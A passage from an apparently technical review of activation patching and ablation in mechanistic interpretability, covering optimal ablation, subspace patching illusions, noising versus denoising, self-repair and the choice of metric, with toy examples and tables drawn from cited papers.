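For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as replacing the activation with the best constant. Its correlation with counterfactual ablation is 0.59, so the two methods rank the components quite differently, and an analyst who kept the top ten under each would probably keep different ones. Li and Janson attribute all the excess damage to spoofing because their definition counts only information about the particular prompt as deleted. Miller and colleagues would attribute some of the same damage to zero ablation testing a wider task.

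The choice of replacement also has a large effect on circuits. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits of 1,000 edges and ablated everything else. Learned constants brought the circuit's output closest to the full model's, with a KL divergence 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

Circuits that researchers had built by hand also looked better under optimal ablation. The best IOI circuit of the same size as the manual one had only 29% less loss, whereas under the other ablations, circuits with fewer edges than the manual one had 84–85% less. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method because the manual circuits arguably contain the important components. This argument is somewhat circular, since ablation tests are supposed to establish whether the circuits contain those components.

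A learned constant is trained to keep the loss low, so it may supply something useful that the component never supplied. When an analyst trains one for every ablated component, part of the score may come from the constants rather than the circuit.

In a separate experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson overwrote the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a learned constant instead of Gaussian noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the highest recovery under noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. These results suggest that fewer attention layers matter for recall than the noise results imply. However, the constant was trained to maximise recovery, which partly explains the higher peak but does not as easily explain the lower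 recovery in the middle layers.

Optimal ablation doesn't combine easily with every search. The best constants depend on what else the analyst has ablated, so ACDC would have to retrain them for every candidate circuit. The benchmark paper *MIB* (2025) avoids this by training one vector per component in advance, for up to 1,000 steps, and reusing it throughout the search. It also trains the vectors to minimise error on the task's data instead of distance from the intact model's output. Each vector suits a component ablated alone, but may suit it less well when hundreds of others are ablated too.

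### Mean, resampled and token-replacement patches in symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of data points. van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, looked for circuits in a transformer that does this by writing formulas one token at a time from a vocabulary of about 20. They wanted to know which parts of its encoder lead it to write an operator such as "sin" or "log", and they compared three patches:

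- The mean patch is the average activation over 1,000 equations from training.
- The resample patch is computed for each equation separately. It averages over versions in which other, unrelated operators take the place of the target, so it is really a local mean.
- The token-replacement patch comes from a single version with the closest related operator, such as "cos" for "sin".

They first patched the whole encoder, which should remove the operator from the output. Then they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved the model's accuracy.

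| Operator | Patch | Operator still in the top three with everything patched | Components in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin | Mean | 0% | 57 |
| sin | Resample | 24% | 63 |
| sin | Replacement by cos | 70% | 69 |
| log | Mean | 12% | 50 |
| log | Resample | 54% | 84 |
| log | Replacement by exp | 33% | 70 |

When every activation was replaced with one from a cosine equation, the model still ranked "sin" among its top three tokens 70% of the time, though never first. This is unsurprising because the curves are so similar and the vocabulary is so small. The problem comes from combining a very close counterfactual with a lenient metric. Van Breda and Acar advise checking that a patch suppresses the behaviour before searching for a circuit.

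The paper recommends mean patching because the circuits it produced were smaller and more often correct. Across all operators and settings, 13 of 28 circuits passed the paper's three tests: the circuit works alone, the model fails without it, and no part of it is superfluous.

The smaller circuits found with mean patching are weaker evidence for the method than they seem. Under mean patching, the log circuit ranks "log" first on 66% of equations, while the full model does so on 31%. The circuit therefore doesn't reproduce the model's behavior, and some of its accuracy may come from the patch, since the average over training equations can include equations that contain log. The size advantage also depends on the metric. When van Breda and Acar selected log circuits by logit score, mean and resample patching both gave circuits of 47 components.

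### Patching a single direction

An analyst can also replace only part of an activation, as Wong and colleagues did when they patched along their probe's direction. Many researchers suspect that models represent features as directions of this kind. For a direction v of length 1:

patched activation = original + (source's projection on v − original's projection on v) × v

The patched activation mixes two runs and may be a vector that no prompt would produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their toy network has three hidden units, which take the values (x, 0, x) on input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect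 the output if it changed but is 0 for every input.

Suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch uses variation in the first unit to change the second, which is normally inactive.

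They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, they looked for a direction that encodes whether the indirect object comes first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. They searched in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work on the circuit had not found important, and in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect downstream.

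| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

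Replacing the activation along one direction in the MLP removes nearly half the logit difference, while replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the original answer. Most of the direction's effect disappears when the part of it that later weights ignore is removed. The same test only slightly reduces the effect of the direction in the residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They call these results discoveries about distributed representations and reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations also vary along inert directions, so even a faithful direction will usually have an inert part. They apply the test to the toy network's third unit, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the inert part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from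 input 5 into input 1 along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the only unit that carries the signal.

This counterexample depends on how the remainder is scaled. Wu and colleagues keep it at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, gives 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the result worse. But the rescaled patch also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial in the toy case, because a rotation of the hidden layer exchanges the directions' roles. They add that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

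Wu and colleagues also count a patch that flips only 4.2% of answers as finding nothing. They point out that a patch can remove half of a tiny logit difference, say by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing behaviour. This is true in general, but the logit difference in IOI is large, and removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues anticipated the objection about the low flip rate, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three with this much effect would reliably change the answer.

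Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could pass such a test, because the patched model only has to return the other fact's answer.

The two teams nevertheless agree on where the position information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they flipped about 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% by intervening on the MLP. Patching the whole MLP layer still gives the best evidence about its role. If the layer normally passed on the position of the names, swapping its entire activation should have pushed the model towards the other name, and it didn't. The learned direction shows that one can steer the model from this layer, but not that the model normally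 uses the layer to pass on the names' position.

### How far patched activations stray

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem more generally. If the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives the patched point (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that for any shape except a box aligned with the axes, some pair of activations will produce a patched point outside the shape.

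They also measured the divergence for three methods: adding the mean difference between two classes, replacing activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features), and a variant of DAS. In all three cases, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. These measurements don't carry over directly to ordinary patching of heads, because all three methods construct new vectors, while a head's output copied whole from another prompt is itself a natural activation. The layers around that head may still receive a combination of activations that wouldn't otherwise occur.

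Divergence along a direction that the next weights map to zero doesn't change what they compute, and Grant and colleagues call this harmless for most claims about the computation as a whole. They call divergence pernicious when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, and they build a small network to show how this happens.

The network takes four numbers and adds the outputs of three units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive. A sum above 0 means class A. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit is active only if the first two numbers add up to more than the last two, which never happens naturally. To turn B into A, the analyst adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now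 outputs A, but only because the third unit is active. The patch seems to confirm the hypothesis, but it works through a unit that no natural class A input activates.

The same patch turns the second B activation into (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). This also gives A, but through the first unit, which one of the natural A inputs also uses. The same patch can therefore be misleading on one prompt and defensible on another. Mean ablation can also mislead in this network. The average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a sum of 0, so the network does not assign the mean of class A to class A.

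Some effects of a patch appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, the first patched activation gives A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and a third class, C, when it is above. With natural activations, no context value below 1 would produce C. An analyst who tested only low context values would miss this. Grant and colleagues therefore advise reporting how far patched activations diverge from natural ones and repeating the patch in different contexts.

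Grant and colleagues also propose adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended feature values. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On synthetic data, training on the penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and directions learned with less divergence transferred better to unseen classes. Because the target is an average, it can have the same defect as the class A mean. They also acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

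*reward-lens* turns these ideas into an automatic check. The library measures how far a patched activation lies from a set of clean ones, relative to their natural spread, and flags the patch if the distance is large. It then labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. This rule is cruder than the theory behind it, because a patch with no effect on the tested prompts may still change the output in another context, and because whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the analyst wants to make.

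## Patching corrupted into clean runs, or clean into corrupted

Resample ablation with a corrupted prompt is a form of noising, which shows what breaks in a clean run, while denoising shows what comes back in a corrupted one. In published work on IOI, Wang and colleagues found their heads by noising, whereas Zhang and Nanda denoised one head at a time and detected only some of them. The two directions measure different effects because the rest of the model is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising.

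### An AND circuit and an OR circuit

Suppose two components, A and B, determine a logit difference that is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In an AND circuit, the difference is 4 only if A and B both have their clean activations. In an OR circuit, one clean activation is enough. In an additive circuit, each clean activation contributes 2. A and B are interchangeable in each circuit, so the results of patching A also hold for B.

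| Patch | AND circuit | OR circuit | Additive circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A alone | 4 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 2 |
| Denoise A alone | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 2 |
| Noise A and B | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| Denoise A and B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 4 |

An analyst who noises one component at a time finds both parts of the AND circuit and neither part of the OR circuit. With denoising, the results reverse. If L(A, B) is the logit difference for given states of the two components, then:

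noising effect of A = L(clean, clean) − L(corrupted, clean)

denoising effect of A = L(clean, corrupted) − L(corrupted, corrupted)

The formulas differ only in the state of B. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives +4 for the AND circuit, −4 for the OR circuit and 0 for the additive one. The difference is positive if A matters more when B is working than when it isn't, and negative if A matters less.

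In a real model, B stands for everything else that differs between the two runs. The more the prompts differ, the more corrupted inputs remain when a single component is restored, and the less likely that component is to bring the behaviour back by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising typically has low sensitivity and noising high sensitivity, and they recommend narrow prompt changes partly because these make the two methods more similar in sensitivity.

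Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the same logic to sort the edges of real circuits. They search GPT-2 small once by noising and once by denoising. They label an edge AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and additive if both do. To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing a second additive edge added a lot. The OR edges into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same role, as one would expect of spare copies, while AND edges usually came from heads with different roles. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applies the same sorting rule in its study of how further training changes circuits.

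The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps far more, some additive edges will appear only there and be mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep about the same number in both. But removing the shared edges from two sets of about equal size leaves about the same number in each, so this choice forces the numbers of AND and OR edges to be about equal, whatever the model is like. Their finding that a greedy search such as ACDC yields nearly equal numbers of the two is thus little evidence about GPT-2.

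Most automated searches use only noising, so they tend to miss spare edges. When Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising, removing the resulting circuit hurt the model's performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. On its own, the combined circuit reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising circuit, and both did better than the denoising circuit.

### Denoising finds a cross-section

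In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" model, a head copies "Nobel" and a neuron responds only when it receives both "Nobel" and "Peace", so the circuit has an AND structure. Suppose the corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Noising any one part (either word's embedding, the head or the neuron) destroys the answer, so noising finds every part. Denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone gives the neuron "Nobel" and a random word, and the neuron doesn't respond.

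Patching the neuron alone succeeds because a component's clean activation already includes the effects of the earlier components that act through it, even though those components are still corrupted in the patched run. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a successful denoising patch covers a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of components or paths that together intercept every route the relevant information takes to the output.

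The same difference appears when patching paths. Restoring two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to bring back "Prize". To preserve the answer while noising everything else, the experimenter has to keep both of those paths clean, along with the path from the head to the neuron.

For example, a circuit might have two chains, A → B → C and D → E → F, with an output that needs both C and F. Restoring B and E brings back the full behaviour, because C and F recompute from clean inputs and the corrupted values of A and D no longer reach the output. Any pair with one component from each chain would also work, so there are nine sufficient pairs. Two analysts could correctly report pairs with no component in common, such as A and D for one and C and F for the other. Noising would find all six components, since corrupting any one of them breaks its chain.

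Patches late in a network can therefore easily be sufficient. Copying the whole residual stream after the last layer restores the output completely but reveals nothing about how the model computed it. Restoring several layers at once, as some studies of factual recall do, also makes a patch more likely to cover a full cross-section.

### Self-repair

OR structures matter in practice because ablating an important component often causes later ones to make up for some of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. In IOI, for example, backup name movers helped limit the fall in logit difference to 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the same three heads lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. Ablating the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of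 the heads' individual effects.

McGrath and colleagues named this behaviour the Hydra effect in 2023 and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that the compensation was about 70% of the ablated component's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring, since the remaining 30% is usually large enough to see. But compensation can still change how components rank. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and later heads make up 70% of its loss, noising it lowers the difference by only 0.6. A head that adds 1 and has no backup would lower it by 1 and appear more important.

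The size of self-repair is the gap between what a component contributes directly to the output and what the model loses without it. *reward-lens* compares these two quantities in two reward models and finds that direct contributions do not predict patching effects (mean rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03). It suggests that redundant pathways compensate for the patched components, which may be part of the explanation. A component that acts mainly through later components would also have a small direct contribution and a large patching effect, without any repair.

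According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair systematically and found late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda also attributed part of the effect to renormalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits, so removing one contribution can make the others larger. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

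Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, and that it is already at work in the intact model. Their test task is to judge whether a statement is true or false, in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model they identified one or two MLP neurons, the core, that account for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's activation step by step and measured the contribution of later components. A dose of +1 is the core's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They found that a later component's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

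contribution = baseline + gain × dose

A component with a negative gain is a counterweight, which opposes the core whenever the core is active. For example, a counterweight with a baseline of +1 and a gain of −1 contributes 1 − 1 = 0 at the normal dose and 1 at a dose of 0. Ablating the core would therefore make an idle component appear to switch on, even though its response to the core had not changed.

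Of 81 later components, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each component's line to three doses and tested it at two intermediate ones. The median error was 9% of the component's range of responses. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the components they checked. The response is therefore gradual, but it could still be a smooth curve that is only approximately straight, and the line fails beyond a dose of −1. The sample also over-represents components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

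Suppose a head writes 4 to the logit difference and a counterweight cancels half of whatever the head writes. Noising the head then lowers the difference by 2 and denoising it raises the difference by 2, so both directions understate what the head writes by the same amount. If instead a backup takes over only when the head fails, noising understates the head's role but denoising may not. Running both directions on the same head would therefore help distinguish a counterweight from a backup.

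Other evidence suggests that self-repair combines several responses. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from the language model Pythia-410M. The backup response grows as more heads are removed, while heads that normally suppress copied tokens do so less, until the suppression is almost gone by the tenth removal. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads does not reproduce the backup response. The backup heads must therefore respond to changes that reach them by other routes, which an experiment on those direct connections alone would miss.

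### Backups that neither direction finds

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a main head and its backup as an OR gate. The comparison explains why noising understates the main head's importance, but it makes the backup seem easier to find than it is. In the toy OR circuit, A and B both carry the signal in the clean run, whereas a backup name mover contributes little in that run. Copying its clean activation into a corrupted run therefore also does little. Noising it does little too, because the main heads are still working. Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments on IOI detected none of the eight backup name movers.

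To find such heads, one has to remove the main heads first. Gong and colleagues score each remaining head u as follows:

score of u = effect of ablating u after removing the main heads − effect of ablating u in the intact model

On IOI, this score ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen head of another kind 94% of the time. The best method that examines only the intact model reaches 67%. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, causing similar damage. The score's figure fell from 94% to 40%, so it depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

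The method is less precise than readers may infer from the 94% figure. Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, and the average precision, which is highest when the backups are all at the top of the list, was 0.56. The analyst also has to know the main heads in advance.

### Reading the two results together

With both directions in hand, each component has one of four patterns:

| Noising effect | Denoising effect | Usual reading | Example |
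|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The signal passes through this component, or the component makes a large contribution of its own | The neuron that promotes "Prize" |
| Large | Small | The component works only in combination with others | The head that copies "Nobel" |
| Small | Large | Other components can do the same job | A or B in the OR circuit |
| Small | Small | The component plays little or no part in the difference between the prompts, or it is a dormant backup | A backup name mover |

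Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, patched in both directions on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, in 71 pairs of prompts with different time horizons. Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect. Noising it disrupted the choice by about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is complete disruption. Denoising it recovered 0.39 less, or about 0.17. For attention in layer 25, recovery exceeded disruption by 0.11.

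Rios-Sialer and colleagues call disruption minus recovery the "redundancy gap" and interpret a positive gap as a sign of redundant encoding. The toy circuits suggest the reverse. If other components held copies of the same signal, corrupting layer 24 would do little damage and restoring it would recover a lot, so the gap would be negative. A large positive gap matches the AND pattern, so layer 24 more likely depends on other components that were still corrupted in the denoising run. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the paper also describes the layer's two scores as roughly balanced.

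The paper ranks components by the mean of their disruption and recovery scores, so a component with disruption 0.6 and recovery 0 would tie with one that scored 0.3 on both. The first pattern suggests a joint role and the second an independent one, so it is better to report the scores separately.

Deciding which effects count as small can be just as difficult. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) patches one block (a group of layers) at a time in a model that combines several kinds of astronomical data. The two directions agree for block 1 and differ for later blocks. Noising any later block removes at most 3.6% of the accuracy gap between the clean and corrupted runs, but the corrupted run is so poor that even a substantial loss is a small share of that gap. Noising block 2, for example, lowers R², the share of variance that the model explains, from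 0.931 to 0.892, a loss equal to 62% of the advantage the model gets from combining data types.

### What necessity and sufficiency leave open

A purely additive circuit can look redundant if the analyst only checks whether the answer flips. Suppose the logit difference is −2 in the corrupted run, and three components each add 3 when clean, making it +7 in the clean run. Denoising any one component raises the difference from −2 to +1 and flips the answer, so each is sufficient. None is necessary, because noising any one only lowers the difference from +7 to +4, which leaves the answer unchanged. Yet on a normalised scale, each component accounts for a third of the gap in both directions. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model, in which several components can each be sufficient without any being necessary.

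The same paper warns against treating ablation and patching as measures of the same quantity. In its model, patching a component changes the output in proportion to the difference between the component's values on two prompts, while ablating it changes the output in proportion to its value on one prompt. A component whose value is 0 on the receiving prompt and 5 on the other can have a large effect when patched and none when ablated.

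Showing that a component is sufficient or necessary does not show that it is unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to moving from "intervening on these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism", since other pathways may be equally sufficient. It recommends testing both directions in practice, but also holds that necessity is a claim about a specific input, which requires a model of what stays fixed when the component changes. Neural networks make this requirement easier to meet, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it fixed. Averaging is a harder problem, because a mean fall of 1 in the logit difference could come from a fall of 1 on every prompt, or from a fall of 4 on a quarter of the prompts and no change on the rest. In the second case, the component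 is unnecessary for most prompts.

Even a component that passes both tests may carry information other than what the analyst supposes. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a further check for the "Nobel Peace Prize" model. If the path through the head carries only the word "Nobel", the model should still predict "Prize" when the path's activations are replaced with those from a prompt that keeps "Nobel" and changes "Peace". If it no longer does, the path was carrying more than that word.

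## Choosing the metric: logit difference, probability or KL divergence

A patch changes the model's score for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2), and the analyst has to reduce these changes to one number. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the normalised logit difference as standard. Other metrics can give the same patch a very different score, and some cannot detect certain attention heads at all.

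### Five metrics and what they miss

In these formulas, r is the right answer, r′ is the chosen wrong answer, and t is any token. Sums run over the whole vocabulary, and logarithms are natural.

| Metric | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | logit(r) − logit(r′) | Changes that move both answers equally; every other token |
| Probability | P(r) = exp(logit(r)) / Σ exp(logit(t)) | Falls when P(r) is already near 0, and rises when it is near 1 |
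| Log probability | log P(r) = logit(r) − log Σ exp(logit(t)) | Rises when P(r) is near 1; which other tokens gained or lost |
| KL divergence | Σ P_clean(t) × log(P_clean(t) / P(t)) | Whether a departure from the clean output helps or hurts the task |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which r has the highest logit | Any change that leaves the top token the same |

In a denoising experiment, the effect on probability is P(r) in the patched run minus P(r) in the corrupted run. For KL divergence, Zhang and Nanda take the corrupted run's divergence from the clean output and subtract the patched run's. A positive effect means the patch brought the output closer to the clean one. In a noising experiment, KL divergence loses this sign because the clean run has a divergence of 0 from itself, so corrupting a component can only increase the divergence, whether that component was helping or hindering.

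KL divergence weights each token by its probability in the clean run. On IOI, about half of this weight falls on tokens that are neither of the two names and are unrelated to which name the model predicts.

### The softmax with two possible answers

Suppose the model could answer only "Mary" or "John". If the logit difference is d, the probability of "Mary" is

P(Mary) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The table shows the metrics as d rises in steps of 2. The KL divergence is calculated using a clean run with a logit difference of 4.

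| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Log probability | KL divergence from the clean run | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | −6.00 | 5.80 | John |
| −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 | 3.86 | John |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 2.00 | John |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.60 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.07 | Mary |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0 | Mary |

Raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to the probability, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds 10 and from −6 to −4 adds less than 2. Suppose the logit difference is −6 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, and five heads each add 2. Denoising any one of them closes a fifth of the gap in logit difference but only 1.6% of the gap in probability. An analyst using probability might conclude that none of the five heads matters, although together they account for the whole behaviour.

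Log probability tracks the logit difference closely when the logit difference is low and flattens out when it is high. KL divergence behaves in much the same way here, because the clean run assigns almost all its probability to "Mary".

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logit differences are the more natural unit for a transformer. Apart from the final rescaling, the logit difference is a linear function of the residual stream, so the components' contributions to it add up. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of the other components, whereas its effect on probability depends on what they contribute.

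In an example using GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", patches at successive layers are scored by several metrics. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and barely changes at other layers. Probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference increases only modestly, and then levels off while the logit difference keeps rising. Someone who plotted only rank or only probability could conclude that layer 15 or layer 17 is decisive, although the logit difference shows no single decisive layer.

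### Negative heads that probability misses

When Zhang and Nanda replaced S2 with the indirect object, logit difference and KL divergence detected both of the IOI circuit's negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, but probability detected only 10.7.

Probability can miss harmful heads because it cannot fall below 0. In the corrupted run, the model gives "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so no patch can score lower than −0.03. The mean effect across all heads is 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the cut-off for a harmful head, two standard deviations below the mean, is 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. Patching a head would have to lower the average probability from 0.03 to 0.003 to reach that cut-off. Head 11.10 scores −0.022 and goes undetected, even though patching it removes nearly three-quarters of the probability.

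Under Gaussian noise, the average probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run is 0.13, and the metric detects both heads. If only the two candidate answers are counted, a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 lowers the logit difference by about 1.3. Starting from 0.13, the same change in logit difference would lower the probability by about 0.09, four times as much.

The problem gets worse as the corruption gets stronger. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the average probability of the original indirect object fell to 0.0005. Neither negative head was then detectable using probability, though both were still detectable using logit difference. This is a problem because three random names are the natural choice for confirming a finished IOI circuit. Noising should be less affected, since the clean run starts at about 0.48, which leaves room for the probability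 to rise when a negative head is corrupted. On a task where the clean model is nearly certain, however, the probability could barely rise, and noising would have the same problem.

KL divergence has no such floor, but it doesn't reliably detect negative heads either. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and the indirect object, it missed both negative heads, whether they used replacement or noise.

The metrics also disagree outside IOI. With token replacement in both tasks, the same detection rule gives these lists:

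| Task and effect | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, helpful | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Greater-than, harmful | none | none | 10.7 |
| Docstring, at the argument's name | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5 | none | none |
| Docstring, at the last position | 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |

Logit difference and KL divergence detect every head that probability detects. The heads that probability misses include head 6.9, which is part of the published greater-than circuit. Only KL divergence marks head 10.7 as harmful in the greater-than task.

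### The case for and against logit difference

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference mainly because it cancels effects that the two answers share. Their example is a head that raises the logits of all names. This head helps the model complete the sentence but doesn't help it choose between "Mary" and "John", so it should not be included in the IOI circuit. If "Mary" has a probability of 0.49, "John" 0.015 and all other words 0.495, adding 2 to the logits of both names raises the probability of "Mary" to 0.86 but doesn't change the logit difference.

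The same subtraction can produce false positives. In the invented Eiffel Tower example, a patch that raised the "Paris" logit from 11 to 12.5 and left "Rome" at 13 had an effect of 0.25. A patch that lowered "Paris" to 10 and "Rome" to 10.5 would have the same effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the corrupted model usually puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can lower that answer more than the right one. They advise checking the two answers separately. Log probabilities are safer for this than raw logits because the baseline of raw logits is arbitrary.

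The logit difference also depends on which wrong answer the analyst picks. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris", and a patch adds 2 to the logits of "Paris" and "London" but leaves "Rome" unchanged. The logit difference rises by 2 if the wrong answer is "Rome" and stays the same if it is "London". It also stays the same if a patch makes "the" the most likely next word without changing the logits of the two cities being compared.

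The cancellation that makes logit difference attractive can fail when a task has many right answers. For greater-than, Zhang and Nanda add up the logits of all the years above the starting year and subtract the sum for all the years below it. There are 67 two-digit numbers above 32 and only 32 below, so a component that adds 1 to every year's logit raises this metric by 35. Comparing the means of the two groups would restore the cancellation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses the logit difference only where each answer is a single token, as in IOI. For subject-verb agreement and greater-than, it uses the difference between the two groups' total probabilities, which avoids the problem of unequal group sizes but reintroduces the softmax.

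### KL divergence and task metrics in an automated search

KL divergence doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any next-token prediction. It also penalises a circuit for doing the task better than the full model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran ACDC with different metrics in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that this penalty matters most in automated searches.

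ACDC removes an edge if doing so worsens the chosen metric by less than a threshold. With logit difference as the metric, cutting a negative name mover head improves the score, so ACDC removes its edges however low the threshold is. ACDC never recovered these heads with this metric. With KL divergence, cutting a negative head worsens the score because it moves the output away from the full model's, but the effect is small. At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all from the published IOI circuit and none of them negative. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 0.004, ACDC recovered the negative heads, along with many heads that the original IOI study had not reported.

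They also compared the metrics by how well each search recovered published circuits. The table gives the area under the curve that plots correctly recovered edges against false ones as the threshold varies. A perfect search scores 1 and guessing scores around 0.5. The task metrics are logit difference for IOI and docstring, and probability difference for greater-than.

| Search method | Metric | Docstring | Greater-than | IOI |
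|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| ACDC | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork probing | KL divergence | 0.937 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| Subnetwork probing | Task metric | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.707 |
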